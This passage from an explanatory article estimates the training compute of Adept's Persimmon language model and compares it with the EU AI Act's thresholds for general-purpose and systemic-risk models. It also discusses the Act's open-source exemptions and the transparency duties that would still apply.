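The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can competently do many different tasks. To decide which models these are, the Commission looks first at how much computation went into training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximation for large language models:

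C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the weights. Persimmon's 737 billion tokens give two estimates, depending on whether P is the nominal 8 billion parameters or the full 9.3 billion:

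6 × (8.0 × 10⁹) × (737 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.5 × 10²²

6 × (9.3 × 10⁹) × (737 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.1 × 10²²

The European Commission uses the total number of parameters, so its threshold should be compared with the second figure. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the threshold is 10²³ operations, about two and a half times the second figure.

The formula probably underestimates the total for Persimmon. It leaves out the operations that relate tokens to one another, which are negligible for short texts but not for sequences of 16,384 tokens. With Persimmon's 36 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, these add roughly 1.1 × 10²² operations, bringing the total to about 5 × 10²², still only half the threshold.

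Persimmon falls below the threshold because Adept trained it on little text by later standards. One of the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as Persimmon, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. That took 1.3 × 10²³ operations, which exceeds the threshold.

The threshold is only a guide, so a model below it can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. Persimmon could write prose, answer questions and program, but its modest test scores would make it hard to argue that it was unusually versatile.

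Even if Persimmon did qualify, its licence would exempt Adept from some of the duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the developer of a free and open-source model need not prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, as long as it publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. According to the Commission's guidelines, the information on use must cover at least the model's capabilities and limitations, and Adept's single sentence on toxicity might not be enough.

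According to one of two conflicting sources, the chat version's licence is non-commercial. If so, the exemption would not cover that version, because the Commission does not treat non-commercial licences as open-source. Adept would then have had to document the chat model more fully than the base model.

Adept would still have needed a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, and its announcement includes neither. It would have had until 2 August 2027 to comply, the deadline for developers of models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

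None of these duties would have required Adept to make Persimmon less toxic. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce risks only for models with "systemic risk". That category normally starts at 10²⁵ training operations, about 200 times what Adept used.
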